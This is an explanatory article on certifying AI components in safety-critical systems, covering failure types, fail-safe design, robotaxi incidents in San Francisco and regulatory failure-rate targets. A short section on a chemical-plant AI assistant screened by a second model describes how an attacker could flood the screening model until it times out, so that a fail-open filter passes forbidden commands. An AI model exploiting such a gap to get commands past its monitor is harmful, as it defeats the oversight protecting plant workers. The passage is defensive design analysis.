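# Certifying AI components and rule-based safety mechanisms in safety-critical systems

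## What makes an AI component different from other safety software?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and industrial robots. Some of these systems are extremely dependable. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. In most safety-critical systems, people wrote the safety logic as explicit conditions and actions. Manufacturers now want to add trained models, which can recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in rules, and regulators have to decide what evidence to accept for them.

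A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting. The National Academies point out that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, so a safe system still carries some risk. A safety function is an action that the system must perform to prevent or limit harm. A dangerous failure stops the function from acting when it is needed, and a spurious trip sets it off when there is no danger.

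Verification checks that a component meets its specification. Validation checks that the component serves its safety purpose in its intended setting. Certification is the formal decision, by a regulator or an accredited body, that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. In many industries, the developer presents that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning.

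### One robot cell, guarded in two ways

Suppose a robot arm moves heavy parts inside a cell fenced on three sides, and people sometimes have to walk in through the unfenced side. The hazard is a person within reach of the moving arm, and the safety function is to stop the arm when a person enters.

The usual guard is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. Its short logic stops the arm if anything interrupts a beam and keeps it stopped until someone presses a reset button. *Safety Light Curtains and Robotic Work Cells* describes a curtain with two outputs, which installers wire in series so that one faulty component is less likely to prevent the arm from stopping. OSHA's *Presence Sensing Devices* summarises US workplace rules for a similar guard on power presses. If the device itself develops a fault, the normal stopping action must still work, and the press must not begin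 another stroke until someone has corrected the fault.

A light curtain reacts to a delivery vehicle just as it does to a person, and factories lose production at every needless stop. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich have therefore built a prototype that guards the arm with cameras. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images, and a trained neural network looks for people and vehicles in them (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). The arm stops if the network finds a person but carries on if it finds only a vehicle. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a related description, adds zones, so that the arm slows when a person comes near and stops when they come closer. Products of this general kind already exist. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced certification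 of a camera sensor at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, the grades that standards attach to safety functions.

A machine-learnt component consists of a network and its pre-processing, post-processing and hardware. Kurzidem and colleagues in Munich tested their component on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about one in four. They had deliberately filled the test set with hard cases, so the figure is not an estimate of the miss rate on an ordinary shift. The situations that caused trouble are more informative: people partly hidden behind a box they are carrying, people in unusual poses such as bending to tie a shoe, and people in clothing that changes their outline, such as a fire protection suit. The researchers added conventional motion detection as a fallback for such cases.

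### Random and systematic failures

Both guards can have random failures, which come from wear or physical disturbance. For example, a lamp in the curtain can dim, a relay contact can weld shut, or a camera can lose power. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of thousands of relays and use it in their calculations.

A systematic failure starts from a mistake. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, describes it as having a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate (reproduced in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). Suppose an installer mounts the curtain so close to the arm that a person walking briskly reaches the arm before it stops. Every part works, but the guard fails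 each time someone walks in fast enough. Replacing the curtain with a new one in the same place wouldn't help, and a second curtain beside the first would fail along with it.

A systematic failure therefore needs both a fault already present in the system and a condition that triggers it. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incorrect sensor readings among the possible triggers. The fault may lie dormant for years. If the trigger occurs at irregular times, so do the failures, and Lundteigen and Rausand accept that one can then argue that the failures occur randomly, even though the trigger always leads to the failure.

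Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. Bugs cause failures "when the input data activate them", according to the ISO definition reprinted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that methods designed for random hardware failures suit software badly, because measuring a failure rate does little to uncover the design mistake behind it. By similar reasoning, aviation practice sets a numerical limit on hardware's probability of failure but assigns software only a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must work.

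### Where the probability comes from

A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, although Khlaaf, like many people, calls machine learning models "non-deterministic" and gives this as one reason the methods fit them even less well. Such a network consists of a fixed set of numbers and a fixed series of arithmetical steps. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, states that an input identical to an earlier one always produces the same response. If the camera's detector misses a certain image of a crouching worker, it will miss that image every time, so its errors are systematic failures.

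The detector installed in a factory stays fixed after training, but it can seem random. Sensor noise, lighting and small movements alter the pixels, so two photographs of the same worker are almost never the same input, and the detector can find the worker in one frame and miss him in the next. Training also involves chance, although the factory installs only one of the possible results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy between attempts to reproduce one training run on different platforms.

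Even a fixed network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and graphics processors may change the order or even the algorithm from run to run. For strict repeatability, engineers therefore have to fix the computing conditions as well as the network.

What varies, then, is mainly the input. Pai uses this to define a failure probability for a model. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an input and *y* the correct response to it. Let the indicator **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) equal 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let Pr<sub>*X*</sub>(*x*) be the probability that *x* is the input that arrives. Then

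$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

The formula adds up the frequencies of all possible inputs that the model gets wrong. The table does this for the camera cell with invented numbers. Every input in the table shows a person, so every error is a dangerous failure.

| What the image shows | Probability of this input | Error indicator | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
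| Worker walking upright | 0.940 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker carrying a box | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker crouching | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Worker in a protective suit | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| All inputs | 1.000 | | 0.020 |

The detector is deterministic, yet it fails on 2% of inputs. Suppose that during a week of maintenance more people crouch, so that crouching makes up 20% of the inputs and walking upright falls to 75.5%. The failure probability rises to 0.205, about ten times as high, although the network is unchanged. This probability depends on both the model and the workplace, which is why distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and real use, matters so much. The table is simplified in that it groups an enormous number of different images under "Worker crouching". A real detector would get some of them right and some wrong, and Pai's sum runs over the individual images.

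The formula is not specific to neural networks and could also apply to a program with a bug, where the indicator would equal 1 for inputs that activate the bug. But aviation's guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid such numbers. Pai departs from this practice by placing the model's errors in a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure. The justification is that inputs arrive with some long-run frequency, so errors do too, and they can be treated like random failures when setting a requirement. Pai does not extend this to checking whether a finished component meets the requirement. Successive camera images resemble one another, so a detector that has just missed a crouching worker is likely to miss him again a moment later.

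Language models, which generate text, are the main exception to all this, because many of them include a deliberate element of chance. Such a model calculates a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. With the common method set out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the probability of token *i* is

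$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is its score and *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. Imagine a model that must answer whether an image contains a person, with a score of 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and no other candidates. At a temperature of 1 it answers "no" about 27% of the time, for the very same image. In Pai's sum the indicator would then have to give way to a probability of error for each input.

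Even this randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output depends entirely on its starting state. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a run is reproducible if that state, the model, the input text, the method of drawing tokens and the numerical environment are all fixed. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot fix all of these. The provider processes requests from several users together, and the make-up of the batch can slightly alter the scores before any token is drawn.

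### Rules have a written specification, learnt components have examples

The light curtain's logic and the camera's detector are both deterministic, and both fail systematically when their designers make a mistake. For certification, the most important difference between them is what an assessor can check them against.

The light curtain has a written specification. Leaving timing aside, its logic depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether something is interrupting a beam, whether the device has found a fault in itself, whether someone is pressing reset, and whether the arm is already stopped. These combine in sixteen ways, so an engineer can write down the required action for each combination and test them all. The specification may still be wrong or omit a case that later turns out to matter, but people can read it and argue over it.

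Nobody can draw up such a list for the detector, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible values. A general rule cannot replace the list either, since no one knows how to define a person in terms of pixels. Kurzidem and colleagues describe this as a paradox. Machine learning is most useful exactly where a full specification cannot be written, but the lack of one makes the result hard to verify. They write that "the training data represent the specification." The National Academies agree and conclude that such a specification "will always be incomplete", because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

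Developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly. Training examples can also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Presumably the bears in its training pictures tended to stand in snow, so "bear" and "snow" fitted the examples about equally well. A written requirement to recognise the animal would have ruled out using the snow.

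Developers can write down part of the specification by describing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work. They can then gather data to cover it. The Munich team did this in some detail, even specifying a maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for people in the cell. Such a description determines which situations the data must include, but it cannot provide the correct answer for an image that nobody has collected, and Pai's error indicator requires the correct answer for every input.

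The National Academies' Finding 3-1 is that learnt components have significant error rates because they sense their surroundings incompletely and are statistical by nature. The committee puts no figure on "significant", and the rate will differ greatly from one task to another. The two causes call for different remedies. More and better data can reduce the statistical errors, but detecting a worker who is completely hidden behind a stack of pallets would take another camera or another kind of sensor. The light curtain largely avoids this problem because it only has to detect whether anything has crossed a line, and the fence forces everyone who enters to cross it.

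Finding 3-2 is that decisions based on a learnt component's output inherently involve uncertainty, so the system has to hedge against it or act to reduce it. The committee's example is a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and approach, which limits the possible harm and gives the cameras a better view. In the robot cell, the arm could slow whenever the detector's confidence is low, and stop if the doubt persists. This would bring back some of the interruptions that the cameras were meant to remove.

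## Should a system stop, open, close or keep running when it fails?

If a camera in a robot cell loses power, the arm can stop and wait for a technician, because a stopped arm can seldom hurt anyone. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning the system can remain in it without causing unacceptable harm. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its flight controls must keep working after a failure. Designers of doors, valves, trains and cars have to choose the response case by case.

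### Valves, doors, signals and flight controls

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when part of it fails. In the gas line of an industrial burner, for example, an electric current holds a shutdown valve open against a spring. If the current stops, the spring closes the valve and the flame goes out. The same circuit runs through the flame detector and the pressure switches, so a fault in one of these can also break the circuit and close the valve. Mechanical railway signals use gravity instead of a spring. A cable pulls the signal's arm up to "clear", and if the cable snaps, the arm drops to "danger", the equivalent of a red light. In both designs, the riskier state lasts only as long as the current or the cable maintains it.

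A fail-open barrier lets things through when it fails, and a fail-closed barrier blocks them. The burner's valve fails closed. A blowdown valve, which releases gas from a pressurised vessel to a flare, fails open, because trapped pressure could burst the vessel. A fire door may need to do both. Its electric lock should release when the power fails so that people can get out, but the door itself should still swing shut to hold back the fire.

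"Open" and "close" cause confusion in systems that have both valves and switches. An open valve lets fluid flow, whereas an open switch stops the current. When a switch in the burner's circuit opens, the valve closes.

A fail-silent component delivers either a correct output or none at all. Other parts of the system can therefore treat missing output as a sign of failure, and a standby computer can take over. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure. Some aircraft controls achieve this with three identical computers. If one computer's output differs from that of the other two, the system ignores it and keeps using the others. If one of the remaining two then fails, their outputs differ and the system cannot determine which is correct, so it switches off. This is acceptable only if the crew have another way to fly the aircraft.

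### How to choose a failure state

A system that enters its safe state more readily will have fewer dangerous failures but more spurious trips. For example, the light curtain's second output can stop the arm if the first one sticks, but it can also stop the arm by mistake. Workers who are tired of needless stops may disable the guard. Some spurious trips injure people directly. A ventilator that shut down whenever a sensor failed would endanger any patient unable to breathe without it, so it would be safer for it to sound an alarm and keep pumping.

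Designers can work through the choice in four steps.

1. List the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each part can fail. The burner's valve can lose power, stick open, leak or close too slowly, and a wire to one of its sensors can break.
2. Find the safe state for each failure mode. For the burner it is always "gas off". For the robot arm it is usually "stop", but if the arm has already pinned someone against the fence, stopping keeps the person trapped and the arm should release them.
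3. Check that the system can reach the safe state in time. If the arm needs half a second to come to rest, a person walking at the Munich team's maximum of 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the meantime, so detection has to begin at least that far from the arm's reach. A valve that has stuck open cannot reach its safe state at all, which is why plant operators test such valves by moving them part of the way while the plant is running.
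4. Check what harm the safe state, or the move into it, can cause. A valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave down the pipe and damage it. A train that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel has obeyed its signal and put its passengers in danger.

If no state passes the third and fourth checks, the designer has to make the system fail-operational, which usually requires duplicate equipment and a way to tell which copy has failed.

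### Wrong answers that raise no alarm

The fail-safe designs of the burner valve and the railway signal rely on a failure taking something away, such as current or cable tension. Learnt components can also fail this way, for example when a camera goes dark or a program crashes, and ordinary fail-safe design handles both. But a trained model can also return a wrong answer on time, in the right format and with a high confidence score. In the camera cell, a detector that misses a crouching worker sends the arm the same "no person" message it sends for an empty floor, so the message cannot trigger the safe state.

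Conventional equipment has silent errors too, and engineers have found ways to expose some of them. For example, an accelerator pedal's sensor may use only the part of its electrical range between 20% and 80%. A broken wire or a short circuit gives a reading of 0% or 100%, which no pedal position can produce, so the car's computer recognises the fault. Nobody has found a similar reserved range for recognition errors, because "no person" is a normal output for a detector. Silent errors are also much more common in learnt components. No manufacturer could sell a light curtain that missed people as often as the Munich detector did in its deliberately difficult test.

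### Abstention and its limits

Developers can make some silent errors detectable by letting the model abstain. The detector gives a probability with its answer, and if that probability is too close to 0.5, the system treats the answer as missing and slows or stops the arm.

The threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an image shows a person, *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of carrying on when someone is there, and *C*<sub>stop</sub> the cost of a needless stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

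$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a person is 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop, the arm should stop whenever *p* exceeds 0.0001. This ratio is invented, but any threshold implies one, though many engineers would refuse to weigh an injury against a needless stop.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. The National Academies therefore ask for calibrated components, in which statements given a probability of 0.99 are true 99% of the time. They say calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble what the component will encounter in use. But a small dataset can hardly be enough for probabilities as small as 0.0001. Among 10,000 images with that score, we would expect one to show a person, and a count of zero, one or two would fit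 a true rate of 1 in 10,000 about as well as a rate of 1 in 5,000.

Calibration also holds only on average. Suppose a detector declares 10,000 images empty, each with 99.9% confidence, and ten of them show a person. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but all ten images may show crouching workers, and a confidence threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject the other 9,990.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder still, because the model's probabilities cover only the answers it has learnt to give. The National Academies recommend that every learnt component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. The detector compares the network's internal representation of the new input with those of known inputs, so it can miss a new feature that the network doesn't represent. The committee calls deep networks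 "lazy" because they represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required. If every vehicle in the Munich training set had been empty, a network could have learnt to recognise vehicles without representing what was on top of them. The detector might then treat a worker riding on a trolley as an ordinary trolley.

Novelty detectors are also hard to test, because developers who collect novel examples will usually want to train on them, after which the examples are no longer novel. Developers can hold some back for testing, but the result is informative only if the novel inputs the system later encounters resemble the examples they collected. According to the committee's Finding 3-7, nobody can check that assumption before the system goes into use.

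A related safeguard is a detector that recognises when the system has left its operational design domain, so that the system can refuse to operate there. For example, a car approved only for fine weather could need to detect fog. The committee wants such a detector to catch essentially all departures with an acceptable rate of false alarms, which is the same trade-off as between dangerous failures and spurious trips. If the car uses a trained vision model to recognise fog, the detector itself makes silent errors.

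### When a screening model times out

Software filters, like valves, can be designed to fail open or closed. In a chemical plant, for example, an AI assistant might propose commands to the control system while a second model classifies each command as allowed or forbidden. Ordinary code around the second model gives it two seconds to answer. If no answer arrives, a fail-open filter passes the command on and a fail-closed filter holds it back.

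Whether a filter should fail open or fail closed depends on the command. Blocking an instruction to open a valve does little harm in most situations, but blocking an instruction to shut down a leaking pump could be serious. The code can treat the two differently if someone has identified the safe state for each command. An attacker who can flood the screening model with requests until it times out can exploit either choice. A fail-open filter would then let a forbidden command through, while a fail-closed filter would block legitimate commands, which may be what the attacker wanted.

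Failing closed protects only against failures the filter detects, such as timeouts. If the screening model wrongly returns "allowed" before the deadline, the filter detects no failure and lets the command through. Suppose that out of 100,000 commands, 200 time out, and the model answers on time for 50 forbidden ones but wrongly allows 5 of them. A fail-closed filter holds the 200 but lets the 5 through. The model's error rate therefore needs separate evidence.

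The two failures also need different remedies. Retrying often works after a timeout, since the load on the computer may have fallen, but it is useless after a wrong answer if the model is deterministic.

### The minimal risk condition

A stopped car is not necessarily safe, and the industry uses the more careful term "minimal risk condition". SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over and bring the car to that condition, while at level 4 the automated driving system must be able to do it alone.

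*J3016* allows the car to halt in its current path, leave the traffic lanes before stopping or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a standard for the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition, classes a straight stop and a stop within the lane as the two simplest types. Besides mechanical faults, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists departure from the operational design domain and a human driver's failure to respond as reasons for stopping.

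Most of *J3016*'s examples of system failure are hardware faults, such as a broken radar, a failed computing module, a burst tyre or a loss of electrical power. A vehicle can detect all of these. Two incidents in San Francisco involved no such fault in the vehicle, and they went wrong in opposite ways.

### A car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but ran her over, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned.

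| Time after impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
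| 5.8 s | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

The system was programmed to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which could have been sensible after a real side impact because it clears the lane. With a person under the car, the safe response was to stay still. The system had different responses for different kinds of collision, but it misclassified this one as a side impact and chose its response accordingly. The engineering investigation found no hardware or software failure, so there was no fault signal to override that choice. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track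 them. The car stopped early because it measured one wheel turning at the wrong speed, a much cruder signal than the camera image.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff, who connected while it was still moving. He suspects that earlier public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, trying to reduce one harm from stopping made a worse one possible. There is no direct evidence of this motive, but the later correction is consistent with his view of the design. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise stated that the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the new version.

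Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly, according to Cruise, because the company had not disclosed the dragging.

### Cars that should have kept moving

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars occasionally ask remote staff to confirm their decision before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) quoted a resident who found five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment and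 whose driver had to swerve between them.

Asking for confirmation is a form of abstention, and it is reasonable for a single car at a single dark signal, but it relies on someone having time to answer. Waymo has not published its figures, but suppose that 20 remote assistants need 30 seconds for each request, and so can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, waits are short. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation procedure during its early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, which means fewer requests and more reliance on each car's own decisions.

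The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo gave its account. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might not clear the jam. Waymo's account supports the overloaded queue as the main cause but does not rule out the other explanations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of immobile robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to park, but traffic was already heavy by then.

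### Should any stop count?

Smith had proposed a stricter definition almost four years earlier, in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022). He distinguishes the condition an automated driving system can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may again be the best the system can do. But the car can still be driven and the shoulder may be clear, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, which the system has failed to reach.

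Smith argues that the definition becomes circular without such a floor. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that can stop satisfies it, and level 3 can no longer be distinguished from level 4. He accepts that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. His floor would not have helped the pedestrian in 2023, because Cruise's car was trying to leave the traffic lane, as he would normally expect it to. The floor would need an exception for collisions in which the car cannot establish where everyone is.

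The terminology is changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A proposed amendment to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate, since stopping reduces some risks and may create others. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, so a car stopped in the middle of an intersection could count as a success. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

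The European Union's AI Act is even less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve this robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore one option among others, and the article does not define a safe state or require developers to show that their systems can reach one. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

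## What failure rates do regulators require?

Some regulators set numerical safety targets for safety functions. A safety target is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous event per hour, per flight or per demand (an occasion when the safety function has to act). To set one, engineers need to know how severe the harm would be, how often people come near the hazard, and how much risk is tolerable. The National Academies point out that setting the tolerable risk too high reduces safety and setting it too low holds back innovation.

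### From tolerable risk to a target

The gas burner from the previous section can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the flame goes out unexpectedly once every two years. If the gas keeps flowing, there is a 20% chance of an explosion, and someone is close enough to die in it 10% of the time. Without a shutdown function, the burner would cause 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 deaths per year. If the tolerable frequency is 0.00002 deaths per year, or one in 50,000 years of operation, then the shutdown function may fail on at most this fraction of demands:

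$$P_{\max}=\frac{F_{\text{tolerable}}}{F_{\text{demand}}\times P_{\text{explosion}}\times P_{\text{person nearby}}}=\frac{0.00002}{0.5\times 0.2\times 0.1}=0.002$$

Halving the time people spend near the burner would double the permitted failure probability. The target therefore depends heavily on estimates of exposure, and these can be poor. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, lists probabilities that manufacturers may use in such calculations. It has two entries for flight conditions that require a stall warning, 10<sup>-2</sup> per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per flight from a later study. If every missed warning led to a crash and the limit were 10<sup>-9</sup> crashes per flight, the warning could fail once in 10 million demands under the first entry and once in 4,000 under the second.

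Many standards use a chart instead of this arithmetic. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation. These grades together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no ASIL if ordinary quality management is enough.

### Dividing the target among components

Engineers divide the burner's 0.002 among its parts with a fault tree, working down from the failure to its possible causes. The gas keeps flowing if the flame detector fails, the logic unit fails or the valve sticks. Because any one of these faults is enough, their probabilities can be added when small, so the engineers could allot 0.0006 to the detector, 0.0001 to the logic unit and 0.0013 to the valve.

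Suppose the best available valve sticks on 1% of demands, which is far above its share. A second valve in the same pipe helps, because the gas then keeps flowing only if the first valve *and* the second valve stick. The probabilities of causes joined by "and" multiply if the causes are independent, so both valves would stick on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. But dirt in the gas might jam both valves at once. If a tenth of each valve's failures have a shared cause like this, both valves stick on about 0.0011 of demands. The pair still fits within its share, but more than nine-tenths of the risk now comes from common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

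Aircraft manufacturers do the same calculation for failures that can stay hidden. In the FAA's example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the component it backs up may fail about once in a million flight hours, which keeps the combined rate at 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. The FAA also limits each failure separately, to 1 in 1,000 for the hidden one and about 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour for the other, so a manufacturer cannot offset a very unreliable part with a very reliable one.

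### Where "one in a billion" comes from

The figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's account, British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That left 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour for all system failures together. Checking this total for every aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

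$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\div 100 = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

Both the 10% and the 100 are rough estimates. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, their combined rate would be 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, the same as the regulators' starting figure for accidents from all causes. The FAA has still kept the values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

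Regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition not be expected to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure condition at the limit of once per billion flight hours would occur 0.06 times on average. A hundred such conditions would together occur six times on average, so the fleet's safety depends on most conditions being well below the limit.

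The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and a calculated 10<sup>-9</sup> is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If service experience shows that a failure can happen, that evidence overrides a calculation that it practically cannot. Because failure data are uncertain, the FAA accepts a result up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10<sup>-9</sup>.

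### The current figures

| Field and text | Grade | Figure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic safety systems, IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> per demand, or 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour | Dangerous failures of a safety function |
| | SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> per demand, or 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour | |
| | SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> per demand, or 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour | |
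| | SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand, or 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour | |
| Civil aviation, FAA | Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> per flight hour, for reference only | Each failure condition |
| | Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour | |
| | Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> per flight hour | |
| | Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour | |
| Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | ASIL B (recommended) and C | 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour | Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |
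| | ASIL D | 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour | |
| Railway signalling, IEC 62425 | SIL 4 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour | Dangerous failures of a function |
| Nuclear protection, IEC 61226 (2009 edition) | Highest category | About 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand | The best claim for one system containing software |
| Automated driving, EU Regulation 2022/1426 | None | 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour, indicative | Deaths in operation |

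The burner's target of 0.002 per demand falls within SIL 2. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and electronic flight controls SIL 4, although aviation uses its own severity classes. IEC 62061, the related standard for machinery, stops at SIL 3 because a machine such as a robot arm can injure or kill people but does not cause a catastrophe on the scale of a plant explosion.

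Unlike the other figures, the nuclear figure limits how much reliability a developer may claim for a single system. The calculated probability of hardware failure might be much lower, but a mistake in the specification or design could still make the whole system fail. A plant that needs a failure probability below 10<sup>-4</sup> therefore has to add a second system of a different kind.

For automated driving, a footnote in EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests that 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. The footnote refers to accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

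The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change this footnote when it added rules for automated valet parking. Under these rules, a car parking itself at up to 30 km/h must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. No real system can guarantee this, so in practice the approval authority has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

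### Per demand, per hour and per mile

IEC 61508 uses the per-demand figure for safety functions that have to act at most once a year, and the hourly figure for those that act more often or all the time. The burner's shutdown function acts rarely, so what matters is whether it works when the flame goes out.

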